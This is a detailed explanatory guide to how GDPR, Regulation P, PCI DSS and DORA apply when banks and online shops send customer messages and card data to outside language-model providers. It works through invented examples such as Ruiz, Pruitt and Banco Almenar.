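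A model provider differs a lot from Deloitte in this respect. The SRB gave a limited number of Deloitte's staff a filtered set of comments on one subject. A provider may process millions of a bank's messages and run models that can search the web. It may even have Ruiz's personal chatbot account, in which she described losing the same job. Li's experiment suggests that connecting such details now takes far less time and money, and the court's test takes account of available technology.

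Owning a powerful model, however, doesn't necessarily give a company a realistic way to identify someone. A provider that processes the message automatically, deletes it at once and has no access to the codes would have a good argument that it can't identify Ruiz. A contractual ban on re-identification would help, though it is weaker than the legal prohibition the court mentioned.

The likely results under the two laws are similar, but they can differ at the edges.

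| What the bank sends | Regulation P | GDPR, for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A message with one-off codes and no other identifying details | Probably blind data | Probably not personal data |
| Messages that always use the same code for Ruiz | Uncertain, because the code resembles a customer number | Personal data if the messages together could reveal who she is |
| A message that still mentions Fenwick Dental | NPI if that identifies her | Personal data if the provider could reasonably find her |
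| A coded message, with the table of codes readable on the provider's servers | Probably NPI | Personal data |
| The number of late-payment messages in March | Aggregate information | Not personal data, unless the group is so small that it reveals someone |

The laws differ most on what the bank has to tell its customers. If the message is blind data, Regulation P requires no notice about sending it. The Madrid bank has to disclose the provider in its privacy notice even if the masking is perfect, though it could probably describe a category, such as companies that supply language models, instead of naming Google.

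A bank that adds an assistant years after its customers opened their accounts could have a timing problem. Deloitte had already done its valuation when the SRB collected the comments, so the SRB could easily have mentioned Deloitte. The judgment doesn't deal with a recipient that nobody had thought of when the data was collected. The sensible course is to update the notice before sending the first prompt, particularly since every new message to the assistant collects new data.

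### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The change would have given a model provider a clearer basis for treating masked prompts as outside GDPR.

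The proposal has since lost support. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, said it selectively codified a single element of the SRB judgment, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. By February 2026, a leaked draft from the member states had dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that in July, one of the lawmakers leading the European Parliament's work on the package also opposed changing the existing definition.

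The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. When White wrote, the Parliament still had to settle its own position before final negotiations could begin. A bank should therefore plan around the current definition and the SRB judgment.

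The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, may offer more practical help. Public consultation on them closed on 30 October. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* lists two of the draft's criteria: nobody can link a record to the same person's record in another dataset with high likelihood, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. If a record fails either criterion, the organisation has to examine whether the failure would allow identification in practice.

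Ruiz's message would probably fail the linkage test if it still mentioned Fenwick Dental and the provider also had her personal chats. The stricter version would have a much better chance of passing. The EDPB is also revising its separate guidelines on pseudonymisation to reflect the judgment, and the revised guidelines will matter more to a bank that keeps a table of codes.

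## Card numbers in a chat: PCI DSS

Wells Fargo says its assistant removes account details before calling a model, but a simpler chatbot may forward whatever the customer types. Suppose Dana Pruitt thinks Hollins Outdoor, an online camping shop, has charged her twice. She writes in the shop's support chat, "You billed me twice for my tent. Card 4012 8888 8888 1881, expires 09/28, code 123." The chatbot adds her order history, sends everything to an outside language model and saves the conversation. Pruitt and Hollins are invented, and payment companies use the card number for testing.

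A shop like Hollins normally isn't a financial institution under GLBA. PCI DSS binds it through its contract with its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, is PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). (PCI SSC is the PCI Security Standards Council.)

### How one message brings systems into scope

A system is "in scope" if PCI DSS requirements apply to it. This includes any system that handles card data, could affect the security of that data, or has an unrestricted connection to a system that handles it.

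| System | What it does with Pruitt's message | Why it is in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window and web server | Receive it and pass it on | They transmit the number |
| Chatbot software | Adds her order history and builds the prompt | It processes the number |
| Chat log and backups | Keep the conversation | They store the number and the code |
| Helpdesk tool | Shows the chat to an employee if the bot can't help | It stores and displays the number |
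| Staff login server | Never receives it | An intruder who controlled this server could open the chat log |
| Model provider's machines | Read the prompt and may log it | They process the number, though the provider's own duties are unsettled |

Many online shops let a payment company host the checkout form, which keeps card numbers off their own servers and reduces the number of PCI DSS requirements they must meet. Even if Hollins did this, Pruitt's message has put a card number on its servers. If Hollins also runs everything on one network without internal barriers, the whole network is in scope for PCI DSS.

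Encryption alone generally doesn't take a system out of scope. A supplier that receives only encrypted card data and can't decrypt it, such as a backup company without the keys, may be able to exclude that data from scope. An ordinary model provider can't, because it has to decrypt the prompt.

The standard also covers card data that arrives unsolicited through a channel meant for something else. The company can secure the channel as part of its card systems, or it can securely delete the data and take measures to stop people from sending card data that way. Hollins should choose deletion, since its staff can find an order without a full card number. But it can't call the message unsolicited if its chatbot asked for the number. An instruction to "verify the customer's payment details" might lead a model to ask for it, so Hollins should test what its bot requests.

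### What the chat log may keep

**The security code.** Requirement 3.3.1 forbids storing the code after authorization, even in encrypted form. Authorization ends when the shop receives an approval or a decline, so authorization for Pruitt's tent purchase ended before she opened the chat. Hollins would have a weak argument that no authorization has taken place because she typed the code without making a new payment. That reading would give a shop more freedom to keep the code when it has less reason to have it.

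PCI DSS lets companies meet many of its requirements with their own method if it achieves the same objective, but not Requirement 3.3.1. Banks that issue cards may store codes if their card-issuing work requires it, but that need would rarely justify keeping a copy in a chat log.

Under requirement 3.5.1, Hollins must make the card number unreadable wherever it stores it, including in backups and troubleshooting logs. Encrypting the whole disk isn't enough on a server, because anyone who has logged in can still read the data. Hollins has no good reason to keep card numbers in support chats, and under requirement 3.2.1 it must keep stored card data to a minimum, document a business reason for keeping it, and check at least every three months that it has deleted anything past its retention period.

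If a provider stores the data, Hollins has to work with the provider to understand how it meets the deletion requirement, including for copies in other countries. A provider's ordinary 30-day log could hold a security code that nobody should be storing. If a court ordered the provider to preserve its logs, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, Hollins might be unable to get the code deleted. Conflicting national, state or local law overrides the standard, which would probably protect a provider that obeyed the court.

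Zero data retention avoids most of these storage problems. The standard doesn't require a company to encrypt a card number held only in temporary memory, provided the company removes the number once it has served its business purpose. A provider's cache is harder to classify, because an assessor might treat it as storage if someone could reconstruct the number from it hours later.

### Sending the number

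Requirement 4.2.1 calls for strong encryption when a card number crosses a public network. A properly configured website chat encrypts Pruitt's message on its way to Hollins, and the connection to the model provider should also be encrypted.

Requirement 4.2.2 applies the same protection to "end-user messaging technologies", including chat, email and SMS. Hollins could easily break this rule after the conversation ends, because many support tools email the customer a transcript. If Hollins emails Pruitt a transcript containing her card number, it must use strong encryption, even if she asked for the transcript.

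### The model provider's duties

If the model provider is a third-party service provider, Hollins has five duties under requirement 12.8:

- list the provider and the service it supplies (12.8.1)
- have a written agreement in which the provider accepts responsibility for the security of the card data it handles (12.8.2)
- vet the provider before hiring it (12.8.3)
- check its PCI DSS compliance status at least once a year (12.8.4)
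- record which requirements each company is responsible for (12.8.5)

A certificate or a statement on the provider's website can't replace the written acceptance. Hollins should also check that any certificate covers the model API. Requirement 12.9 obliges service providers to supply the written acceptance and answer customers' questions about compliance, but a model company that never agreed to handle card data might refuse to do either.

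Hollins can meet requirement 12.8 even if the provider isn't compliant. But if the provider stores card data for Hollins and can't show that it protects the data properly, Hollins will fail the parts of its own assessment that cover protecting that data. If Hollins bought the chatbot from a vendor that uses another company's model, the vendor has to manage and monitor the model company.

### When the number turns up in the log

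Under Requirement 12.10.7, mandatory since 31 March 2025, companies must have a procedure to follow when they find stored card numbers where they don't expect them. If a routine scan finds Pruitt's number in the chat log nine days later, Hollins has to decide whether to delete it or move it to a secure system, and check whether a security code is stored with it. Hollins also has to work out how the number got there and fix the cause.

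Deleting a card number from a chatbot's records also means finding the other copies. Hollins should check the helpdesk ticket, the backups, any emailed transcript and any search index built from old chats, and ask the model provider to delete its copy. The standard calls for a secure method of deletion.

Hollins's incident plan must also provide for notifying the card networks and its acquirer of a suspected or confirmed security incident. It isn't obvious that a stray message from one customer counts as a security incident. Hollins should ask its acquirer in advance whether it does, and particularly what to do if the scan finds 3,000 card numbers instead of one.

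### Which version of a number may enter a prompt

In PCI DSS, masking means hiding digits on a screen or printout while the system still holds the full number, a narrower meaning than in the earlier discussion of removing names from prompts. Requirement 3.4.1 limits what most staff can see to the first digits, which identify the issuing bank, and the last four. Masking doesn't protect a prompt, because the software may send the model the full number while the employee sees only "1881".

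Truncation removes digits from the stored number, and nobody can restore them without another source. If Hollins keeps the first six and last four digits, the missing six have a million possible combinations, but only 100,000 are valid because the last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others.

If Hollins also stores an ordinary hash of the number (a scrambled value that is always the same for a given card), a computer could hash all 100,000 candidates in under a second and find the match. PCI DSS therefore requires hashes that use a secret key (Requirement 3.5.1.1).

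A token here is a value that replaces the card number, not one of the units into which a language model splits text. An index token is a reference, such as CARD-58Q2, that can be linked to the card only through a secure table. A payment token is a substitute that the card networks accept for payments.

The standard has no list of what may enter a prompt, but its requirements suggest these answers.

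| Version | What the model receives | May it enter the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Full number | 4012 8888 8888 1881 | Only if every system that handles it, including the provider's, meets the standard |
| Security code | 123 | It shouldn't, since any log that kept it would break requirement 3.3.1 |
| Masked on screen only | The full number | Same as the full number |
| Truncated number | 4012 88** **** 1881 | Yes |
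| Last four digits | 1881 | Yes, and with an order number they are usually enough |
| Keyed hash | A long string of letters and digits | Yes, if the provider doesn't have the key, but it tells the model very little |
| Index token | CARD-58Q2 | Yes, if the model can't use it to look up the card |
| Payment token | Often 16 digits, like a real card number | Yes, with limits on how anyone can spend it |

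### The Council's documents on AI

PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, sort their advice on AI systems into "must", "should not", "should" and "may". The only "must" is that companies deploy AI systems in compliance with the PCI standards that already apply, and the rest is guidance.

The principles advise against trusting AI systems with unprotected sensitive data because a model may reveal the data in its output and the data may leave the company's control. Companies should keep unsecured card data out of AI datasets and remove sensitive information from training data. If an AI system needs payment data, the principles suggest payment tokens, single-use card numbers or truncated numbers.

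Pruitt's message therefore goes against the principles as soon as it reaches the model. It doesn't automatically breach the standard, which allows a company to process full card numbers on properly secured systems. An assessor would be more concerned about the security code in the log.

One of the principles recommends logging enough, where possible, to audit the prompts and the model's reasoning. A log of every prompt is useful when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, but it would also save every card number that customers type. Hollins should remove card data before writing the log and check that the model's answer doesn't repeat any of that data.

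PCI SSC's earlier AI guidance, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), released that March, is for the assessors who check companies' compliance. PCI SSC's *New Guidance*, which announced it, describes using AI to review documents, create work papers and write reports, and warns of false positives and wrong assumptions. The guidance would be relevant if Hollins's assessor used a model to read the shop's policies, but it doesn't set rules for the shop's chatbot.

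In October 2026, the Council published *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. Malone's *Just Published* calls it an information supplement, a type of document that can't replace or extend PCI DSS. The press release, reprinted in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), says the guidance isn't mandatory and the standard takes precedence.

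According to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), the guidance recommends an inventory of AI systems that records where each model runs and how long it keeps data. It also advises against building one AI system that can reach sensitive data, communicate externally and take unrestricted input from untrusted sources, all of which a support bot can easily do. Hollins could split the work between one agent that reads the customer's message and another that looks up the order without ever seeing that message.

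The Council may also revise the standard. From 3 June to 20 July 2026, it asked the industry whether version 4.0.1 needs changes. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) include a question about which requirements need attention because of AI and mobile technology. jPOS, a payment software project, argues that the access rules fit AI agents badly because they treat every user as either a person or a conventional service account. An agent can act across several systems, and someone can manipulate it through a message.

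### How AI agents pay without seeing the card

AI agents can also buy things for people, which seems to require giving a model a card number. Payment tokens avoid this. Suppose Pruitt asks a shopping agent to buy a sleeping bag from Hollins for no more than $250. A typical token payment would work like this:

1. Pruitt enters her card once, on a secure form that the model can't read.
2. The card network, or a company working with it, issues a payment token for the agent and keeps the real number in a secure vault.
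3. The model chooses a sleeping bag and asks the payment software to buy it. Its request contains the shop, the item and the price.
4. The payment software adds the token, usually with a one-time code that proves the request is genuine.
5. The network checks the token's limits, finds the real card number and asks Pruitt's bank to approve the payment.

Neither the model nor Hollins needs the card number. Mastercard introduced this kind of token for its Agent Pay programme in April 2025, adapting the technology behind contactless phone payments.

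A token can still be worth stealing if a thief can spend it. The Council's principles suggest limiting how much can be spent with it in total, how often it can be used, how long it lasts, or which shop accepts it. Suppose Pruitt's token works only at Hollins, for up to $250, until Friday. If hidden text on a web page tells her agent to buy gift cards from another shop, the payment will fail. But the limits won't stop such text from tricking the agent into buying the wrong $250 item from Hollins.

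The card industry is working on that problem separately. EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, is developing a way for companies involved in a payment to see what the customer authorized the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Mastercard has added trust and intelligence services to Agent Pay.

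Tokens also don't help if an agent fills in an ordinary checkout form with the real card number. The number may then appear in the prompt or in screenshots the agent sends to the model. The October guidance calls for explicit human approval of any agent action involving readable card data.

### Does an accidental recipient become a service provider?

PCI DSS defines a service provider as a business directly involved in processing, storing or transmitting card data "on behalf of another entity". The definition also includes companies whose services could affect the security of the data.

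On a literal reading, the model provider qualifies as a service provider as soon as it processes Pruitt's message for Hollins, since the definition doesn't mention intent. Very Good Security, which sells card tokenization, advises businesses to assess AI providers as service providers under PCI rules. The advice is cautious, though the company profits when businesses worry about card data.

The opposing argument is that Hollins hired the provider to answer questions about tents, not to handle cards. A business must list the service providers with which it "shares" card data or that could affect the security of that data, and sharing suggests something more deliberate than a customer's mistake. The standard also lets a company that receives unsolicited card data delete it and block the channel. It would be odd if Hollins could do this while its provider took on permanent duties because of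 the same message.

The second argument is stronger for a single message that both companies delete promptly. It is much weaker if card numbers arrive every week and Hollins knows it, because the provider is then regularly processing card data for Hollins, whatever the contract was meant to cover. The Council leaves decisions about who must comply to the card networks and acquirers, so Hollins should get its acquirer's answer in writing.

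### Is blocking at input enough?

Hollins can install a filter that blocks card numbers before they reach the model. Such filters usually search for 13 to 19 digits with a valid check digit. About one in ten random numbers of that length has a valid check digit, so the filter may sometimes block a long order number. It may also miss a card number that the customer spells out in words, splits between two messages or sends in a photo.

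The security code is harder to detect because "123" could be a house number. If the filter removes only the card number, the code may still reach the model and the log. The ban on storing codes applies even without a card number. It is safer to reject the entire message and ask the customer to resend it without card details.

A filter on Hollins's server is in scope for PCI DSS because it reads the card number. A filter in the customer's browser can stop the message before it leaves the customer's device, but it won't cover messages that arrive by another route, such as email, so Hollins could use both.

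If the filter catches everything, the provider receives no card data, and there is little reason to bring it into scope. But if customers type card numbers into 100 chats a month and the filter catches 99 per cent of them, one number still reaches the provider every month. Hollins could argue that the standard requires measures to prevent this, but doesn't require them to work every time. An assessor could reply that these leaks aren't accidents, because Hollins can predict them.

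Neither the standard nor the Council's 2025 principles set an acceptable miss rate. Hollins would have a stronger case if it tested the filter with awkward examples, scanned its chat logs for misses and fixed each cause. It should also use zero data retention, so a number the filter misses is less likely to remain in the provider's logs.

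## A European bank using an American provider: GDPR and DORA

Hollins could avoid most of its card-data duties by keeping card numbers out of its chatbot, but a European bank can't avoid GDPR that way because GDPR protects nearly everything the bank knows about its customers. A second EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), governs the bank's dealings with technology suppliers even when a prompt contains no personal data.

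BBVA, a Spanish bank, has one of the largest deployments in the industry. It gave 3,300 employees ChatGPT accounts in May 2024 and agreed in December 2025 to extend ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 staff in 25 countries, according to OpenAI (2025). By June 2026, more than 100,000 were using it, according to OpenAI (2026). They had built over 20,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents. One drafts answers to the roughly 40,000 legal questions about clients that branch managers send each year to a team of nine lawyers. Another pulls information from annual reports and news coverage for credit analysts. BBVA's assistant for customers, Blue, is also built on OpenAI's models.

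These figures come from the supplier's own marketing, which gives 70 per cent as the share of users active each month in one place and each week in another. The marketing doesn't describe what customer data the bank's staff put into prompts. OpenAI publishes its standard terms, but a customer of BBVA's size may have negotiated different ones.

Suppose Banco Almenar, an invented Spanish bank, uses ChatGPT Enterprise on those standard terms and has a similar legal assistant. A branch manager types, "Marta Soler's father died in May. She wants €9,000 from his account for the funeral. Can we pay it?"

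### Legal basis, purpose and what the prompt needs

GDPR itself doesn't protect the dead, but the message is also about Soler, so the bank needs a legal basis for using her data. The contract basis covers only what is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, and the account was her father's. The bank would probably rely on its legitimate interest in answering her correctly. It must weigh that interest against hers, and she can object. Consent would be impractical, because the bank would need another way to answer everyone who refused.

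If the manager added that Soler was being treated for depression, a legitimate interest wouldn't be enough. The bank would also need one of GDPR's special exceptions for health data, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), its standard GDPR contract, assumes that customers won't send sensitive data "unless the user includes it unexpectedly". In a bank, such data is quite predictable, since customers often explain money trouble by describing an illness. The bank should tell staff to leave these details out of prompts, and change the contract if a task needs them.

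The bank may use data only for the purpose it was collected for, or for a compatible one. Answering a question about the father's account easily qualifies, but using the same chats to find people about to inherit and sell them investments probably doesn't. Custom GPTs make this rule hard to enforce, because an employee can create a new use for customer data in an afternoon. The bank could require each GPT to have a named owner and a written purpose before colleagues can use it.

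GDPR also allows the bank to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The assistant would have given the same legal answer if the manager had written "a customer's father has died", without a name. That prompt may still be personal data for the bank, as the coded comments were for the SRB in the Banco Popular case, but it reveals much less.

### The contract with the provider

Banco Almenar decides why and how to use Soler's data, so it is the controller. OpenAI's addendum describes OpenAI as a processor, and Article 28 of GDPR lists what a contract with a processor must contain.

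| Article 28 requires | OpenAI's standard term | What the bank should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Processing only on documented instructions | The contract and the product settings are the instructions | A wrong setting is a wrong instruction |
| Control over subcontractors | General permission for a published list, with 30 days to object to additions | A blog post can count as notice, so the bank should sign up for emails |
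| Help with people's requests | OpenAI refers them to the customer and provides technical measures | The bank has to find the chats |
| Help with breaches | Notice "without undue delay" | There is no fixed number of hours |
| Deletion or return at the end | Either one, as the customer instructs, unless the law requires retention | The clause covers only personal data |
| Audits | At most one a year, at the customer's expense, and a summary of audit reports may replace it where the law permits | DORA can require more |

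Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may depart from its instructions only if EU or member-state law requires it to. OpenAI's exception covers any "applicable law to which OpenAI is subject", which could include an order from an American court like the one in the New York Times case. The EDPB has said that such broader wording doesn't automatically violate the GDPR, but a bank with enough bargaining power should ask for the narrower GDPR wording.

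#### When the provider becomes a controller

A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract describes it as a processor. It then needs its own legal basis and must inform the people concerned and answer their requests. The bank also needs a legal basis for giving it the data.

The provider would clearly become a controller if it trained a general model on Soler's chat, because it would be building a product for all its customers. If Banco Almenar opted in to training, it would be disclosing her data to another controller for a purpose she is unlikely to expect. With a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI is a controller from the start, since no bank is giving it instructions.

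Whether a provider acts as a processor when it checks prompts for abuse is harder to classify, as it is under Regulation P. A processor must keep its service secure and can choose the technical means. An automatic scan fits that role more clearly than staff reading flagged chats to enforce the provider's own policies. The bank has to find out what the provider does with the logs, because the provider's promise to be a processor doesn't settle the question.

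The consequences go further than those under Regulation P's reuse limit. The provider takes on all of a controller's duties, and Soler could claim compensation from it directly.

### Impact assessment and security

A bank must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Applying a new technology to the records of millions of customers would probably qualify. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If the remaining risk is high, the bank must consult its data protection authority before it starts the processing.

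One assessment can cover similar uses, so a bank with 20,000 GPTs could group them, with one assessment for drafting legal answers and another for reading customer surveys. A GPT that rates individual borrowers would need its own. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, and GDPR permits such decisions only in limited circumstances. A rating could still count as an automated decision even if an analyst clicks "approve" each time.

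OpenAI encrypts business data in storage and in transit and offers customers control of their own encryption keys, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The bank still has to close the accounts of people who leave and decide who may share a GPT. If an employee uploads 500 complaint letters to a GPT and shares that GPT with the whole bank, the letters are exposed much as Helen Brandt's file was in the open folder.

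### Sending the prompt to the United States

GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, only on certain grounds, two of which are relevant here. The European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately, and in 2023 it did so for American companies that join a certification scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. If no such decision covers the recipient, the exporter can use standard contractual clauses, model terms approved by the Commission, after checking that the destination's law doesn't undermine them.

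Banco Almenar's contract would be with OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI's addendum allows the Irish company to pass European data to affiliates and suppliers elsewhere on either ground. The bank therefore doesn't have to sign the clauses with the American parent, but it must still choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. It should record which ground applies to each recipient, so that it knows what to change if a court strikes one down.

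OpenAI lets eligible customers store content in Europe, but running the model on chips located there is a separate option. API customers can also choose Europe for the rest of the processing, on supported endpoints. A bank that selects only European storage may therefore still be sending every prompt to the United States to get an answer. It is also a transfer when support staff in California open a log stored in Europe.

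### Chat logs and customers' requests

GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period for chats, but the bank must keep personal data no longer than the purpose of processing requires. OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for choosing retention periods that comply, so Banco Almenar is responsible if it leaves its workspace set to keep chats indefinitely. It might copy the legal answer about Soler into her father's file and delete the chat after 60 days.

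Short retention also leaves the bank fewer chats to search when people ask for their data. Suppose Soler falls out with the bank over the funeral money and requests everything it holds about her. The bank has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. Her request covers chats that mention her, including the assistant's answers. The bank has to search the separate chat histories of tens of thousands of employees, and a search for "Soler" would miss a chat that called her "the daughter in the inheritance case".

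The bank must give Soler a copy of her data, which may mean extracts rather than whole conversations. It can remove details about other people. In a 2014 case about residence permits, the Court of Justice held that facts about an applicant in a legal analysis are personal data but the analysis itself isn't. The bank could therefore probably leave out the assistant's general discussion of inheritance law, but it couldn't leave out a remark that Soler "seems desperate for cash".

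She can also ask the bank to correct a false statement or erase her data. She has a right to erasure if, for example, the bank no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. This right doesn't cover records that the law requires the bank to keep, such as those for anti-money-laundering checks. Under Spanish law, a controller must block data before erasing it, keeping it only for courts and authorities until any legal claims expire. The bank should agree with its provider how to do this before the first request arrives.

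### German guidance on retrieved context

The most detailed official account of retrieval systems is *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities. It isn't binding, even in Germany, and it mostly assumes that an organisation runs the whole system on its own premises. Its advice about the index still applies to a bank that sends retrieved passages to OpenAI, but the bank also has to apply the rules on processors and transfers.

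#### Purpose

Employees who use one system for several purposes need a separate role for each, and the system must assign the right role before they search. A lawyer at Banco Almenar who also helps with marketing campaigns would search Soler's inheritance file only in the legal role. The bank should also divide the index by role, and the DSK recommends checking whether this is possible while preparing the documents.

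Turning a document into embeddings prepares its text for a language model and makes it searchable by meaning, so the authorities also tell organisations to check whether this still serves the document's original purpose. They don't give a general answer. Indexing account files so that staff can answer account questions faster seems to serve the same purpose, but indexing ten years of complaint letters because they might be useful one day has no clear purpose.

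A less familiar risk is that the model may combine the retrieved passage with something it learned about Soler from the internet during training. The DSK call this linking a threat to the purpose limit, partly because it may not be visible in the answer, and ask organisations to look for countermeasures at the design stage. They suggest instructing the model to answer only from the retrieved documents as a way to improve accuracy. This could also help prevent linking, though a model may not always follow the instruction.

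#### Access rights

A bank can restrict which users search which parts of an index, but it can't control which users can get which facts from a model's weights. The DSK therefore considers retrieval suitable even for data that needs more protection, such as health data, provided nobody trains the model on that data and the organisation meets GDPR's other requirements. This supports keeping customer files in the index and not using them for fine-tuning.

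#### Deletion

People's rights of access, correction and erasure cover any personal data in the prompt, the answer, the source documents and the index. Index entries have addresses, so a bank can use ordinary retention tools to find and delete them along with their source documents. The DSK describes fulfilling these rights for the model itself as a largely unsolved problem. Banco Almenar could therefore erase Soler's letter from the index in minutes, but it might never be able to erase it from a model fine-tuned on it.

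### When a paste is a data breach

A personal data breach under GDPR includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority reported that it had received several notifications of data breaches involving chatbots. In one, a family doctor's assistant entered patients' details into a ChatGPT-based program, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024). In another, a telecoms company employee entered a file that included customers' addresses, according to Privacy-Web.

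PPC Land reports that the authority treats it as a breach when employees enter personal data on their own initiative against company policy, and that use the employer has approved may still violate the law in other ways. If Soler's branch manager pastes her father's file into a personal chatbot account, the chatbot company is an unauthorised recipient. In the bank's own ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, the recipient is a processor under contract, and the bank keeps control of the prompt even if it contains more than it should.

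A controller must notify its authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If Banco Almenar's security team confirms at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that an employee pasted 400 customers' names, salaries and account numbers into a personal LLM account, the notice is due by 10 a.m. on Friday. The bank can send what it knows and add the rest later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers without undue delay.

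Unlike some of the American rules, this rule has no minimum number of affected people. Pasting a single customer's medical letter could therefore require a notice, though pasting only "a customer's father has died" probably wouldn't. The bank must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. Failing to notify could lead to a fine, as Pinsent Masons warned after the Dutch statement.

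As with Community Bank's upload, a vendor's promise to delete the data is only evidence about the risk. The 72-hour deadline keeps running while the bank negotiates with the vendor.

### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, the first GDPR fine for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had told users too little, and had no system for checking their ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a breach on 20 March 2023, when some users could see the titles of other people's chats, and hadn't run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

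On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). Under GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.

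The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations that had already ended by then. It had sent Ireland the material on the continuing ones. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante reached its final decision almost nine months after the lead authority changed.

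The court's approach gives a clear date for deciding which authority is in charge, and judges don't have to examine the violations first. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, objects that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland can't, a company could launch a product across Europe, set up a subsidiary once investigations begin, and leave no authority able to fine it for the launch. The article suggests that the Court of Justice may need to resolve this. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations.

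The court made no finding on whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully or gave users enough information, so the judgment doesn't clear ChatGPT. The Garante was pursuing OpenAI over the company's own decisions as a controller, not over a bank's prompts. Even if Banco Almenar hired an Irish processor, the Spanish authority, not the Irish one, would still lead on the bank's own conduct.

The open question of whether the model was trained lawfully affects the bank indirectly. The DSK points out that adding retrieval to an unlawfully trained model does not remedy the unlawful training, and that strict requirements apply to using such a model lawfully. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB likewise expects an organisation to make an appropriate check before deploying a model that someone else trained. No court has decided whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully, so the bank should ask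 the company what legal basis it relies on for training and keep the answer with its impact assessment.

### What DORA adds

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other regulated financial firms in the EU. It is meant to keep them running when their technology fails or comes under attack. A prompt about Soler falls under both GDPR and DORA. A prompt asking for a summary of a steel company's annual report might contain little or no personal data, but DORA still covers the service that answers it.

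DORA covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) services, defined broadly as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted language model fits that definition, and supervisors appear to agree. On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, published a statement on the technology risks of frontier AI. The law firm Goodwin, in its account *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), treats model suppliers as ICT service providers and expects banks to examine them about as closely as they examine cloud companies. The statement sets out how supervisors expect banks to manage the risk, including by keeping an inventory that lists AI components and APIs. It creates no new legal duties and isn't addressed to the model companies.

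Banco Almenar must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and give it to its supervisor on request. The register must include the ChatGPT contract, and it would also have to include a contract with a software vendor that uses OpenAI's models, even if the bank had never dealt with OpenAI itself. If the bank ran a downloaded model on its own machines, it would have no model supplier to list.

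The contract terms depend on whether the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance.

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Extra terms for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The countries where the supplier provides the service and handles data, with notice before a change | Conditions on subcontracting |
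| Incidents | Help from the supplier, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Notice of anything that could seriously affect the service |
| Audit | Cooperation with supervisors | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisors |
| Testing | Staff training, where appropriate | Tested emergency plans, and participation in simulated attacks |
| Leaving | Rights to terminate, and return of personal and other data | A transition period long enough to move elsewhere |

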